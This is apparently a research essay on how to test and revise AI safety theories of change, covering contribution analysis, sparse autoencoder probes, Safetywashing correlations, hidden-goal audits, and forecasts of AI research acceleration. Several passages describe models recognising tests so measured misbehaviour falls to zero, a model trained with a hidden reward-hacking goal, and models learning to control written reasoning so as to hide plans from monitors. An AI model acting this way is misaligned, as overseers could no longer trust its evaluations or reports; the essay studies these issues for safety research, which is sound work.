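In one of BetterEvaluation's examples, evaluators wanted to know whether the work of two forestry research centres in the six countries of the Congo Basin had led to more sustainable forestry. They wrote a theory with five routes from research to practice, and listed the efforts of international charities as another influence. They interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the research had contributed most through national standards for forest management and through the criteria that timber companies must meet for certification.

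The search for rival explanations is the most demanding part. Suppose a developer postpones a release after the deception detector flags the model. The detector may have caused the delay, but the company may also have been short of chips. Mayne and Barbara Befani proposed weighing such evidence with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the detector mattered) / P(evidence if it did not)

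In an invented example, the evaluators start with a 50 per cent chance that the detector mattered. The company then praises the detector in public, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the detector mattered and 0.6 if it did not. This raises the chance to only 57 per cent. The evaluators next find an internal message that orders staff to hold the release because of the detector. They would find such a message with probability 0.3 if the detector mattered and 0.02 if it did not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The message is much stronger evidence than the praise, although the evaluators would usually fail to find one even if the detector mattered.

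### What it can establish without a control group

Evaluators who complete these steps can claim that a programme contributed to a result if the theory makes sense, the staff carried out the planned activities, the expected chain of events occurred and other influences do not account for the result on their own. This is a claim about what it is reasonable to believe, and it is weaker than an experimental finding.

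Mayne took his idea of a cause from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that a cause is often one necessary part of a package of conditions that together produce a result, though a different package could also have produced it. For example, the detector, a safety team with authority and a chief executive willing to lose money might together delay a release. The detector alone would not have been enough, and an order from a regulator could have had the same effect.

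A contribution is therefore different from a counterfactual effect. If the regulator was going to order the delay a day later, the detector contributed to the delay but made almost no difference to the date of release. Contribution analysis also doesn't measure the size of a contribution, so a funder can't use it to find out how many percentage points of risk a grant removed. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, discusses ways to compare causes but argues that there is probably no quantitative answer.

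The method also takes a lot of work. The evaluators Delahais and Toulemonde wrote after five years of practice that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. Asking the people involved whether the programme helped takes much less work, but Mayne argues in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019) that such opinions should not be central to the conclusion. AI safety groups should be particularly careful with these opinions, because a developer has little reason to tell a friendly research group that the group's tool made no difference.

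Contribution analysis has one main limitation in AI safety, which is that it explains only observed results. It could support the claim that a detector delayed a release, but it could not show that the release would have led to a catastrophe. The method also needs informative measures of each link in the theory, and one prominent research programme lacked them for much of a year.

### The sparse autoencoder case

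At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the list has about 3,600 entries, and a single entry may help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts this list into a much longer one, with 131,000 entries in some of DeepMind's experiments. For any piece of text, nearly all the entries in the longer list are zero, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero entries. Researchers hope each entry in the longer list, called a latent, corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as violence.

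Training balances two aims. If *x* is the original list and *x̂* is the reconstruction, a simple version minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many latents at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Allowing more active latents generally reduces the error but makes the result harder to interpret.

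If sparse autoencoders worked well, researchers could read any internal state of a model as a short list of concepts, and most other interpretability tasks would become easier. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do basic research on sparse autoencoders and to apply them to larger models.

#### What researchers measured in 2024

The team mostly judged its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the original activity with a given number of active latents. This was easy to measure and allowed steady progress. But nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to compare the latents with, and nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. The team later wrote that its first six months of work had taught it little about whether its original hope was correct.

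Researchers also measured how well people or language models could explain each latent, but the average of these scores can mislead too. A 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind describes an imaginary autoencoder in which most latents each respond only to one particular pair of words, while a small group of unreadable latents does all the reconstruction. If the autoencoder had 131,000 latents and reconstructed a list of 3,600 numbers, about 97 per cent of the latents could be perfectly clear, but most of those active on an ordinary sentence would be unreadable. The report recommends giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

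#### What practical tests found

For the 2025 report, the team looked for a practical task that should suit sparse autoencoders. It chose detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it could pick up fewer accidental patterns from the training data.

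The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

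The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Another comparison shows how the 2024 measure could miss a problem. The team trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. Performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

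The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team corrected this before running the main tests, so the autoencoders had helped the competing method.

Results on other tasks were also mostly disappointing:

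- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes in difficult conditions. Autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results. Simpler methods could also find faults in data.
- Smith and colleagues cite other groups' negative results on unlearning, and on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity.
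- They also cite a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage.
- Autoencoders proved useful for discovering things that researchers had not known to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

These studies are not completely independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind report and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

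#### Why the team cut back

Smith and colleagues did not think their experiment alone justified changing their research priorities, because a single failure might only mean that they had chosen an unsuitable task. But they argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, tasks where they beat simple methods should be easier to find. The team therefore gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and kept them as one tool among many. The team also suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

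The evidence can be arranged in a table like those that evaluators use in contribution analysis:

| Link in the theory | Evidence by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on large models | Several groups did so | Strong support |
| Lower reconstruction error brings latents closer to the concepts the model uses | Nobody has a list of the true concepts | Unknown |
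| Latents help people do useful work better than simpler methods do | Usually no for probing, unlearning and steering; more promising for unexpected discoveries | Mostly against |
| This work makes a catastrophe less likely | No direct evidence | Unknown |

In 2024 the team mainly measured progress on the second link, where even a large improvement was hard to interpret. The practical tests addressed the third link.

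#### Was the theory wrong, or the measure?

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the probes failed. The autoencoders may have learned the model's concepts imperfectly or missed some of them, which would be implementation failures that better training might fix. But harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not have helped. Accidental patterns may also have had clear latents of their own, so that using only a few latents gave the probes no protection. The team came to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, so the experiment tested the theory less directly than it had seemed to.

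Together, the results count strongly against the ambitious theory that sparse autoencoders would make most interpretability work much easier. They are consistent with a more modest theory that autoencoders help researchers notice things they did not expect.

Choosing reconstruction error as the measure was a separate mistake. Researchers who relied on it could keep improving the autoencoders without finding out how useful they were, though the measure did not make them less useful. The experiment on harmful requests needed fewer than 9,000 prompts and a standard method for comparison, so the team could have run something similar as soon as it had autoencoders for the model.

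### A score that fell to zero

Reconstruction error was hard to interpret, while Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a result that seemed clear but was wrong. Researchers first measured a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent, but the rate rose to about 8 per cent when they suppressed the model's recognition of the tests. According to Nanda, simple steering worked better in this case than more complex methods.

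A small model shows how such a score can improve when behaviour does not. Suppose a system misbehaves in a fraction *m* of situations that it takes to be real, recognises a fraction *a* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

*m* × (1 − *a*)

If *m* is 8 per cent and the system recognises 30 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 5.6 per cent. If a later version recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.4 per cent, a fourteenfold improvement, although the system would behave just as badly in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make people more confident in the wrong answer.

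The 8 per cent figure may not be the true rate either. The researchers only partly suppressed the model's recognition of the test, which could make the figure too low, while any side effects of the steering could make it too high. The tests also put the model in unusually tempting situations, so the rate in everyday use may be very different. The figure still shows that the result of zero could not be trusted. A developer that reports a rate of misbehaviour should also report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, because the rate means little without that information.

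### How a measure stops tracking its target

Economists and AI researchers often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a method's score is the sum of its real benefit and an irrelevant quirk of the test, both normally distributed with the same spread. If a group tries 100 methods and keeps the one that scores highest, its score will on average be about 3.5 units above the mean, where a unit is one standard deviation of the real benefit. Only about half of this lead will come from real benefit.

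The problem gets worse if researchers keep adjusting the winner to raise its score. They will make whichever changes raise it most easily, and those may affect the quirk more than the benefit. The score can then keep rising after the real benefit has stopped growing.

#### Safety scores that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether common AI safety tests mostly measure general ability. If they do, a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

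For their main results, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They combined these into one capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between models. Here it captured about 71 per cent. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

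| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that people would like | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of social stereotypes | 29% |
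| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −67% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests did with one another on average (67.5 per cent). More capable models did better on questions about ethics but behaved less ethically in the games, and they were more likely to tell users what the users wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably predict such differences by argument, and recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety test.

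The formula used to score calibration can affect how closely the score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it states 70 per cent confidence. Researchers sometimes measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose one model always states 50 per cent confidence and is right half the time, while another always states 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, because the second model is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on a test of general knowledge had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

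When scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, a higher score is poor evidence for a theory of change in which safety research caused the improvement, because ordinary progress in AI could have produced it. To test that theory, researchers should compare models of similar capability that were trained with and without the safety method. A highly correlated test can still be useful, because more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

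The correlations may have changed since 2024. The study covered models such as Llama 3. The later case of Sonnet 4.5 showed that a capable model can do well on a behavioural test by recognising that it is being tested. If more capable models recognise more tests, scores for good behaviour could begin to rise with capability even where they used to fall. A developer could then mistake the models' growing ability to recognise tests for an improvement in their behaviour.

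### When scores displace understanding

Practical tests exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders, but the forum critic who called pragmatic interpretability a trap argued in 2026 that relying on task scores tends to displace efforts to understand models. Methods that examine a model's internal activity usually take more work than methods that use only its answers. If researchers judge both by the same score, they will abandon an internal method whenever an easier one does as well, even if the internal method was revealing how the model works. Eventually, they may recognise only rising scores as progress.

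The critic also points to a tool in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers warned that it could describe things that were not there. For example, it might report that a model suspects it is being tested when the activity contains no such suspicion. Such a tool could improve results on a monitoring task and still give its users false beliefs about the model.

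The sparse autoencoder case only partly supports the critic. DeepMind did reduce its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for studying models' internals, because simpler methods scored better. But the team also could not tell whether autoencoders provided understanding when it judged them by reconstruction error, and giving up practical tests would bring that problem back.

A better response is to test the understanding itself, as DeepMind's team also recommends. Someone who claims to understand part of a model should be able to predict the result of a new experiment. For example, suppose researchers claim that a certain pattern of activity represents the thought "this is a test". They could predict that suppressing it will change the model's behaviour in tests but have little effect in conversations the model already takes to be real. If its behaviour changes just as much in those conversations,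 their explanation is probably wrong, even if the suppression gave them the test result they wanted.

### A test with a known answer

An experiment published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic comes closer to a good interim test. The researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes because documents in its training data described scoring systems that favoured chocolate. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to discover it.

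Three of the four teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could talk to the model but had no access to its internal activity or training data. In Mackie's terms, sparse autoencoders were part of one set of conditions that could produce success, but the experiment did not show that success required them.

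This test avoids several of the problems with the earlier measures. The researchers knew the right answer because they had put it there, whereas nobody knows which latents a perfect autoencoder should find. The teams did not know the answer, so they could not tune their methods to produce it. The task was also close to the real problem of finding out whether a model has goals its developers did not intend. A team was unlikely to do well just because the model was more capable, as can happen with a benchmark.

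The result is still only modest evidence that auditors could find a dangerous goal in a future system. Four teams and one model are a small sample. A goal planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident, particularly if it leaves obvious traces in the training data. A more capable model might also try to mislead the auditors. Researchers could address some of these doubts by hiding different goals in several models, removing the most revealing training documents, and giving each team a different method and the same amount of time. They should also decide beforehand how low a method's success rate must be before they stop using it.

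Tests of auditors would also need to include models with no hidden goal, because auditors who expect to find one may see one that isn't there. Suppose that one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden goal, and that auditors detect 75 per cent of such goals but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. Only about 7 per cent of the models they flag would have a hidden goal. Developers who had delayed several releases because of false alarms would probably start ignoring the warnings, and the theory of change would fail at the next step.

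## Rules for reviewing and changing a theory

A bad test result changes a research programme only if somebody is watching for it and the group has already decided how to respond. Military planners have a procedure for this called assumption-based planning. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it developed the procedure mainly to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term.

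### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar of RAND sets out the method in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. According to RAND's summary, an organisation can often trace an unwelcome surprise to an assumption that its leaders never noticed or had forgotten they were making. The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan, including the unstated ones.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it during the life of the plan.
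3. Choose signposts, which are observable events that would show that one of these assumptions is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

The second step keeps the list short. The group with the deception detector needs no signpost for its assumption that it will have electricity, which is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable, or for any assumption that a particular conference will accept its paper, which is vulnerable but which the theory doesn't depend on.

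Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes the role of assumption-based planning (ABP) as relatively narrow. Groups can use it to test and improve plans they already have, but not to decide which plan to make.

### A five-year assumption

Suppose the group began a five-year project in January 2026, assuming that AI would not be able to do most AI research for at least five years. The assumption is load-bearing because, if it is false, new models might appear faster than the group can test its detector on them, and developers might make their most important decisions before the detector is ready. It is vulnerable because forecasters already disagreed by decades about when AI would be able to do most AI research.

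One shaping action would be to support laws or agreements that slow the automation of AI research. A small technical group can't do much to bring these about, so it may have to rely on other people. The group has more control over hedging. For example, it could build a rough but usable detector in the first year, persuade one developer to try it, and document its data well enough for another team to continue the work.

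The group can also rehearse the failure. METR's *Notes* (2026) describe a two-hour exercise in which staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, pretended to have AI that could handle tasks of about 200 hours. A similar exercise might show the group which parts of its plan would still make sense with such AI.

Signposts must also appear early enough for the group to act on them. Suppose the group checks its signposts every three months, takes a month to agree on a change, and needs eight months to turn its research into something a developer can install. It could then need up to 12 months' warning. A signpost that appears six months before AI takes over most research is too late, so the group should build the rough version without waiting for that signpost.

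### The assumption under pressure in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

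If the remaining progress would take five years at the old pace, it would take about 3.8 years at 1.3 times that pace, 2.5 years at twice that pace and 1.7 years at three times. The five-year assumption therefore fails at every speed in METR's range. This calculation assumes that the speed stays constant and that AI gets closer to doing most research as fast as it progresses on well-specified tasks.

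#### How good was the evidence?

METR's main measure was an index combining benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence.

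In the spring, Benjamin Todd had considered rival explanations for an apparent acceleration in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or might have made one unusually large increase in training computation that it could not repeat. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster.

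Controlled experiments can also be unreliable signposts. METR (2026) measured whether AI speeds up software developers, and its estimate for newly recruited developers was small enough to be consistent with no effect. But the experiment probably missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Wider use of AI had made its effect harder to measure, so a signpost can become uninformative just when people need it.

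#### Forecasters who changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its dates later at the end of 2025. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. After METR's report, the group moved its dates earlier again, and its forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Eli Lifland, whose median estimate had been about 2030.

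In public lectures that month, Christiano said there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He stressed that any probability he gave was subjective.

These warnings are not independent. The AI Futures forecasters named METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates, so any mistake in that report would also affect their forecasts.

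#### Forecasters who did not

Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because he already expected rapid progress. He still puts the chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027 below 50%.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the short forecasts because they extrapolate from benchmarks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest to him that AI can manage only much shorter tasks in real work. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued in July, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put researchers out of work.

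Naam and METR could both be right. METR mostly measured benchmark progress at Anthropic, while Naam used data on real work at two other companies, partly because Anthropic had not released anything as detailed. Since the five-year assumption is about real research, the detector group should also track a measure like Naam's, such as the share of research projects that AI completes without correction.

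#### Planning for both

Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast scenario allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. The detector group could avoid both problems by finishing a rough version early and then improving it on each new generation of models.

Rob Wiblin put more weight on speed in eight strategic updates for staff at AI laboratories, which 80,000 Hours (2026) published on 22 October, two weeks before METR's report. He urged them to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or keep it from going badly, and to move immediately if it was not. That is sensible advice for someone whose project will produce nothing before 2030, but anyone who leaves it for work that matters only if AI takes over research in 2027 is still relying on a particular date being right.

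### What different reviews can catch

Signposts help only with assumptions that somebody has already identified. To find the others, a programme needs several kinds of review.

| Kind of review | What it is good at catching | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checks | Problems visible only in private data | Assumptions the whole team shares, and unwelcome conclusions |
| Annual public updates | Gradual changes of goal, and predictions that have come due | Anything that changes within the year |
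| Funders' milestones | Work that is late or unfinished | A wrong theory behind work that is on schedule |
| Outside criticism | Beliefs that insiders take for granted | Facts that the organisation keeps private |

Anthropic reviewed its February risk report internally, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research from outside the company. METR found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR reported in November. METR notes in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

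METR later examined Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR needed private data to reach this conclusion, and Anthropic controls access to it. Outside reviewers who see more private data may therefore depend more on the organisation they are reviewing.

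Annual updates let readers compare a researcher's present plan with earlier ones. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, began a series called *The Plan* in December 2021. He proposed to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and then to build AI that learns human values and acts on them. A year later he said he had privately expected this to take about eight years, and judged that the first year had gone roughly to schedule. He also widened the goal beyond human values, planning to find out which goals an AI's internal concepts can naturally express. These might include accepting correction from people.

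Wentworth also predicted that within about five years the field would have a general roadmap and a shared set of tools. The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2026. The 70 or so agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review suggest that researchers have not converged on a roadmap, though people with different agendas can use the same tools. This prediction is much easier to check than Wentworth's sense that his own work was on schedule.

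Funders' milestones mainly detect implementation failure. A funder that had set quarterly targets for the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders would have missed the weakness that DeepMind's practical tests exposed. A comparison with the simplest rival method would be a better milestone. The funder also needs to avoid punishing bad news, because researchers who expect to lose their salaries if an assumption fails have a strong reason not to check it. It could promise six months of funding for a new direction to any group that reports a failed assumption.

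### Segerie's case against interpretability

One of the best-known outside criticisms in AI safety is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which the French researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted on LessWrong in August 2023. He worked through a list of ways in which interpretability might reduce risk, much of it compiled by Neel Nanda, and argued that nearly all were weak. His main claims were:

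- Auditing a model for deception with interpretability is probably out of reach, and other methods of preventing or detecting deception are more practical.
- Interpretability is a poor way to predict what future systems will do, because researchers mostly use it to explain abilities they have already found by other means.
- Even a complete understanding of models would leave dangers such as misuse and reckless competition.
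- The research could do harm by improving capabilities or giving people a false sense of control.
- Too many junior researchers were choosing it over other safety work.

#### The replies

One reply is that a field can have many weak theories of impact and still be worth funding, because the chance that at least one succeeds may be high. This argument holds only if the theories can fail separately. If nearly all of them require researchers to understand very large models, they will probably fail together.

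Nanda conceded more in his reply, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that interpretability would not give high confidence that a model is honest, but argued that behavioural tests would not either, and that interpretability was worth having as one of several imperfect layers of defence. His reply does not refute Segerie's case against relying on interpretability, but it weakens Segerie's case for moving most people to other work.

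#### How the claims look now

Evidence since 2023 supports part of Segerie's first claim. DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after simple probes detected harmful requests better. Christopher Potts defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but conceded in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on extensive hostile behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

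But the alternatives have also become weaker. In November 2026, METR described research in which AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. In another METR experiment, a small amount of extra training made four models better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, raising average compliance on unfamiliar tasks from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. This is still low, but a model that can control its written reasoning may be able to hide a plan from a monitor. Methods that examine a model's internal activity matter more if neither its behaviour nor its reasoning can be trusted, and suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests revealed misbehaviour that ordinary testing had missed.

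Segerie's worry about capabilities also has some support. Many of the advances that Potts credits to interpretability, such as better designs for one type of language model, improved capabilities rather than safety.

The difficulty of the full task is harder to judge. In October 2026, researchers claimed that most individual neurons have a single meaning that people can label. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought this made the problem look substantially easier but that the first reactions had exaggerated the claim's importance. An auditor could not tell from neuron labels alone whether a model is deceiving anyone. The labels also would not affect Segerie's third claim, since a company can understand its model perfectly and still misuse it.

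### Revision or rescue

Critics may suspect that a theory was revised only to protect it. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, proposed a way to check this in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He observed that when a prediction fails, scientists usually keep their central idea and change one of the assumptions around it, which he thought was often reasonable. He called a series of such changes progressive if each new version predicts something new and at least some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

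The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unknown planet, and each proposal predicted something new. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as the theory predicted, so he supposed that another planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

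Nanda's revised case for interpretability does reasonably well on this test. It implies that internal methods will sometimes catch what behavioural tests miss, and the Sonnet 4.5 result appeared several months after he published it. But the prediction was vague. A stronger version would be that, in the next five audits of models with hidden goals, teams with access to the model's internals will find more of the goals than equally skilled teams without it. People often reply that interpretability is a young field, but this isn't a testable prediction unless they also say when they expect results.

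The new version of the AI Futures forecasts makes a risky prediction that people can check at the end of 2027, although two changes of date in less than a year may look like a rescue. The forecasters allowed for a deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable because a pause would delay the result. But they should say now how large a slowdown would count, so that they can't later use a two-week pause as an excuse. It would be worse if the detector group wrote every January that AI was still five years from doing most research, because no observation could ever contradict that claim.

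Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, since it can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, scientists cannot use the test to decide when to give up. A research group or its funder therefore has to add a deadline by which a new prediction must succeed.

### Changing too seldom or too often

A common complaint is that people neglect theories of change after writing them. This happens easily when a theory shows a route to the goal but doesn't specify who will do each step or by when. A group can reduce the risk by giving each signpost a threshold, a date for the next check and a named person who must report the result.

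Even when a threshold is set in advance, somebody has to decide whether a company has crossed it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR read its November report and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

The opposite danger is changing course so often that nothing gets finished. A group that reorganised its work around the AI Futures dates would have switched to planning for a later arrival in January 2026, and for an earlier one in November. If each change took three months of hiring and preparation, the group would have lost half a year.

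A group can decide whether to finish its current project before starting a new one by comparing the value each would produce per month of remaining work, ignoring months already spent. Suppose the current project needs four more months and will then be worth 10 units, while a new one needs 12 months and will be worth 18. The current project would produce 2.5 units a month and the new one 1.5, so the group should usually finish before switching. If a signpost shows that the current project will be worth only 4 units, its rate drops to 1 unit a month and the group should switch at once.

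Dividing the work into short stages makes this choice easier. If the detector group reviews its plan every six months, it could aim to finish something useful in each period, such as a verified collection of false statements or a test on the latest model. Other researchers could still use the results if the group decided to drop the detector.

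## Case histories of theories that were changed

Real research groups rarely change course as neatly as the invented detector group might. Three changes in AI safety are publicly documented in enough detail to examine. They concern a mathematical theory of intelligence, a plan to have AI do alignment research, and the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of danger.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

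The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that began in 2000 under another name. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem in about 2003. It began full-time technical research ten years later.

#### Mathematics before engineering

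Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain the theory of change behind agent foundations research in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They thought people might build a very capable AI without understanding why it worked, but could not make one safe without that understanding, so some of the theoretical work had to come first.

MIRI used chess as an analogy for its research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can explain why a particular shortcut ought to work. MIRI wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

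One of the problems MIRI worked on was logical uncertainty. Probability theory, applied to logical statements in the usual way, gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so a reasoner who followed it would have to know every digit of pi. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit would sensibly give each of the ten possible values a probability of 10 per cent. MIRI wanted a general account of how to assign such probabilities, because it expected any advanced AI to face questions that the AI had no time to work out fully.

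Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on right away, that few others were studying, that would specifically help in building safe systems, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They accepted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant, but they expected it to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. Of their beliefs, this one about timing later became the hardest to defend.

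#### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 while considering a large grant to the organisation. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, divided the four written papers among themselves, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. A programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

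With one or two exceptions, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing risk. They agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half that period has now passed, and every leading AI system relies on deep learning.

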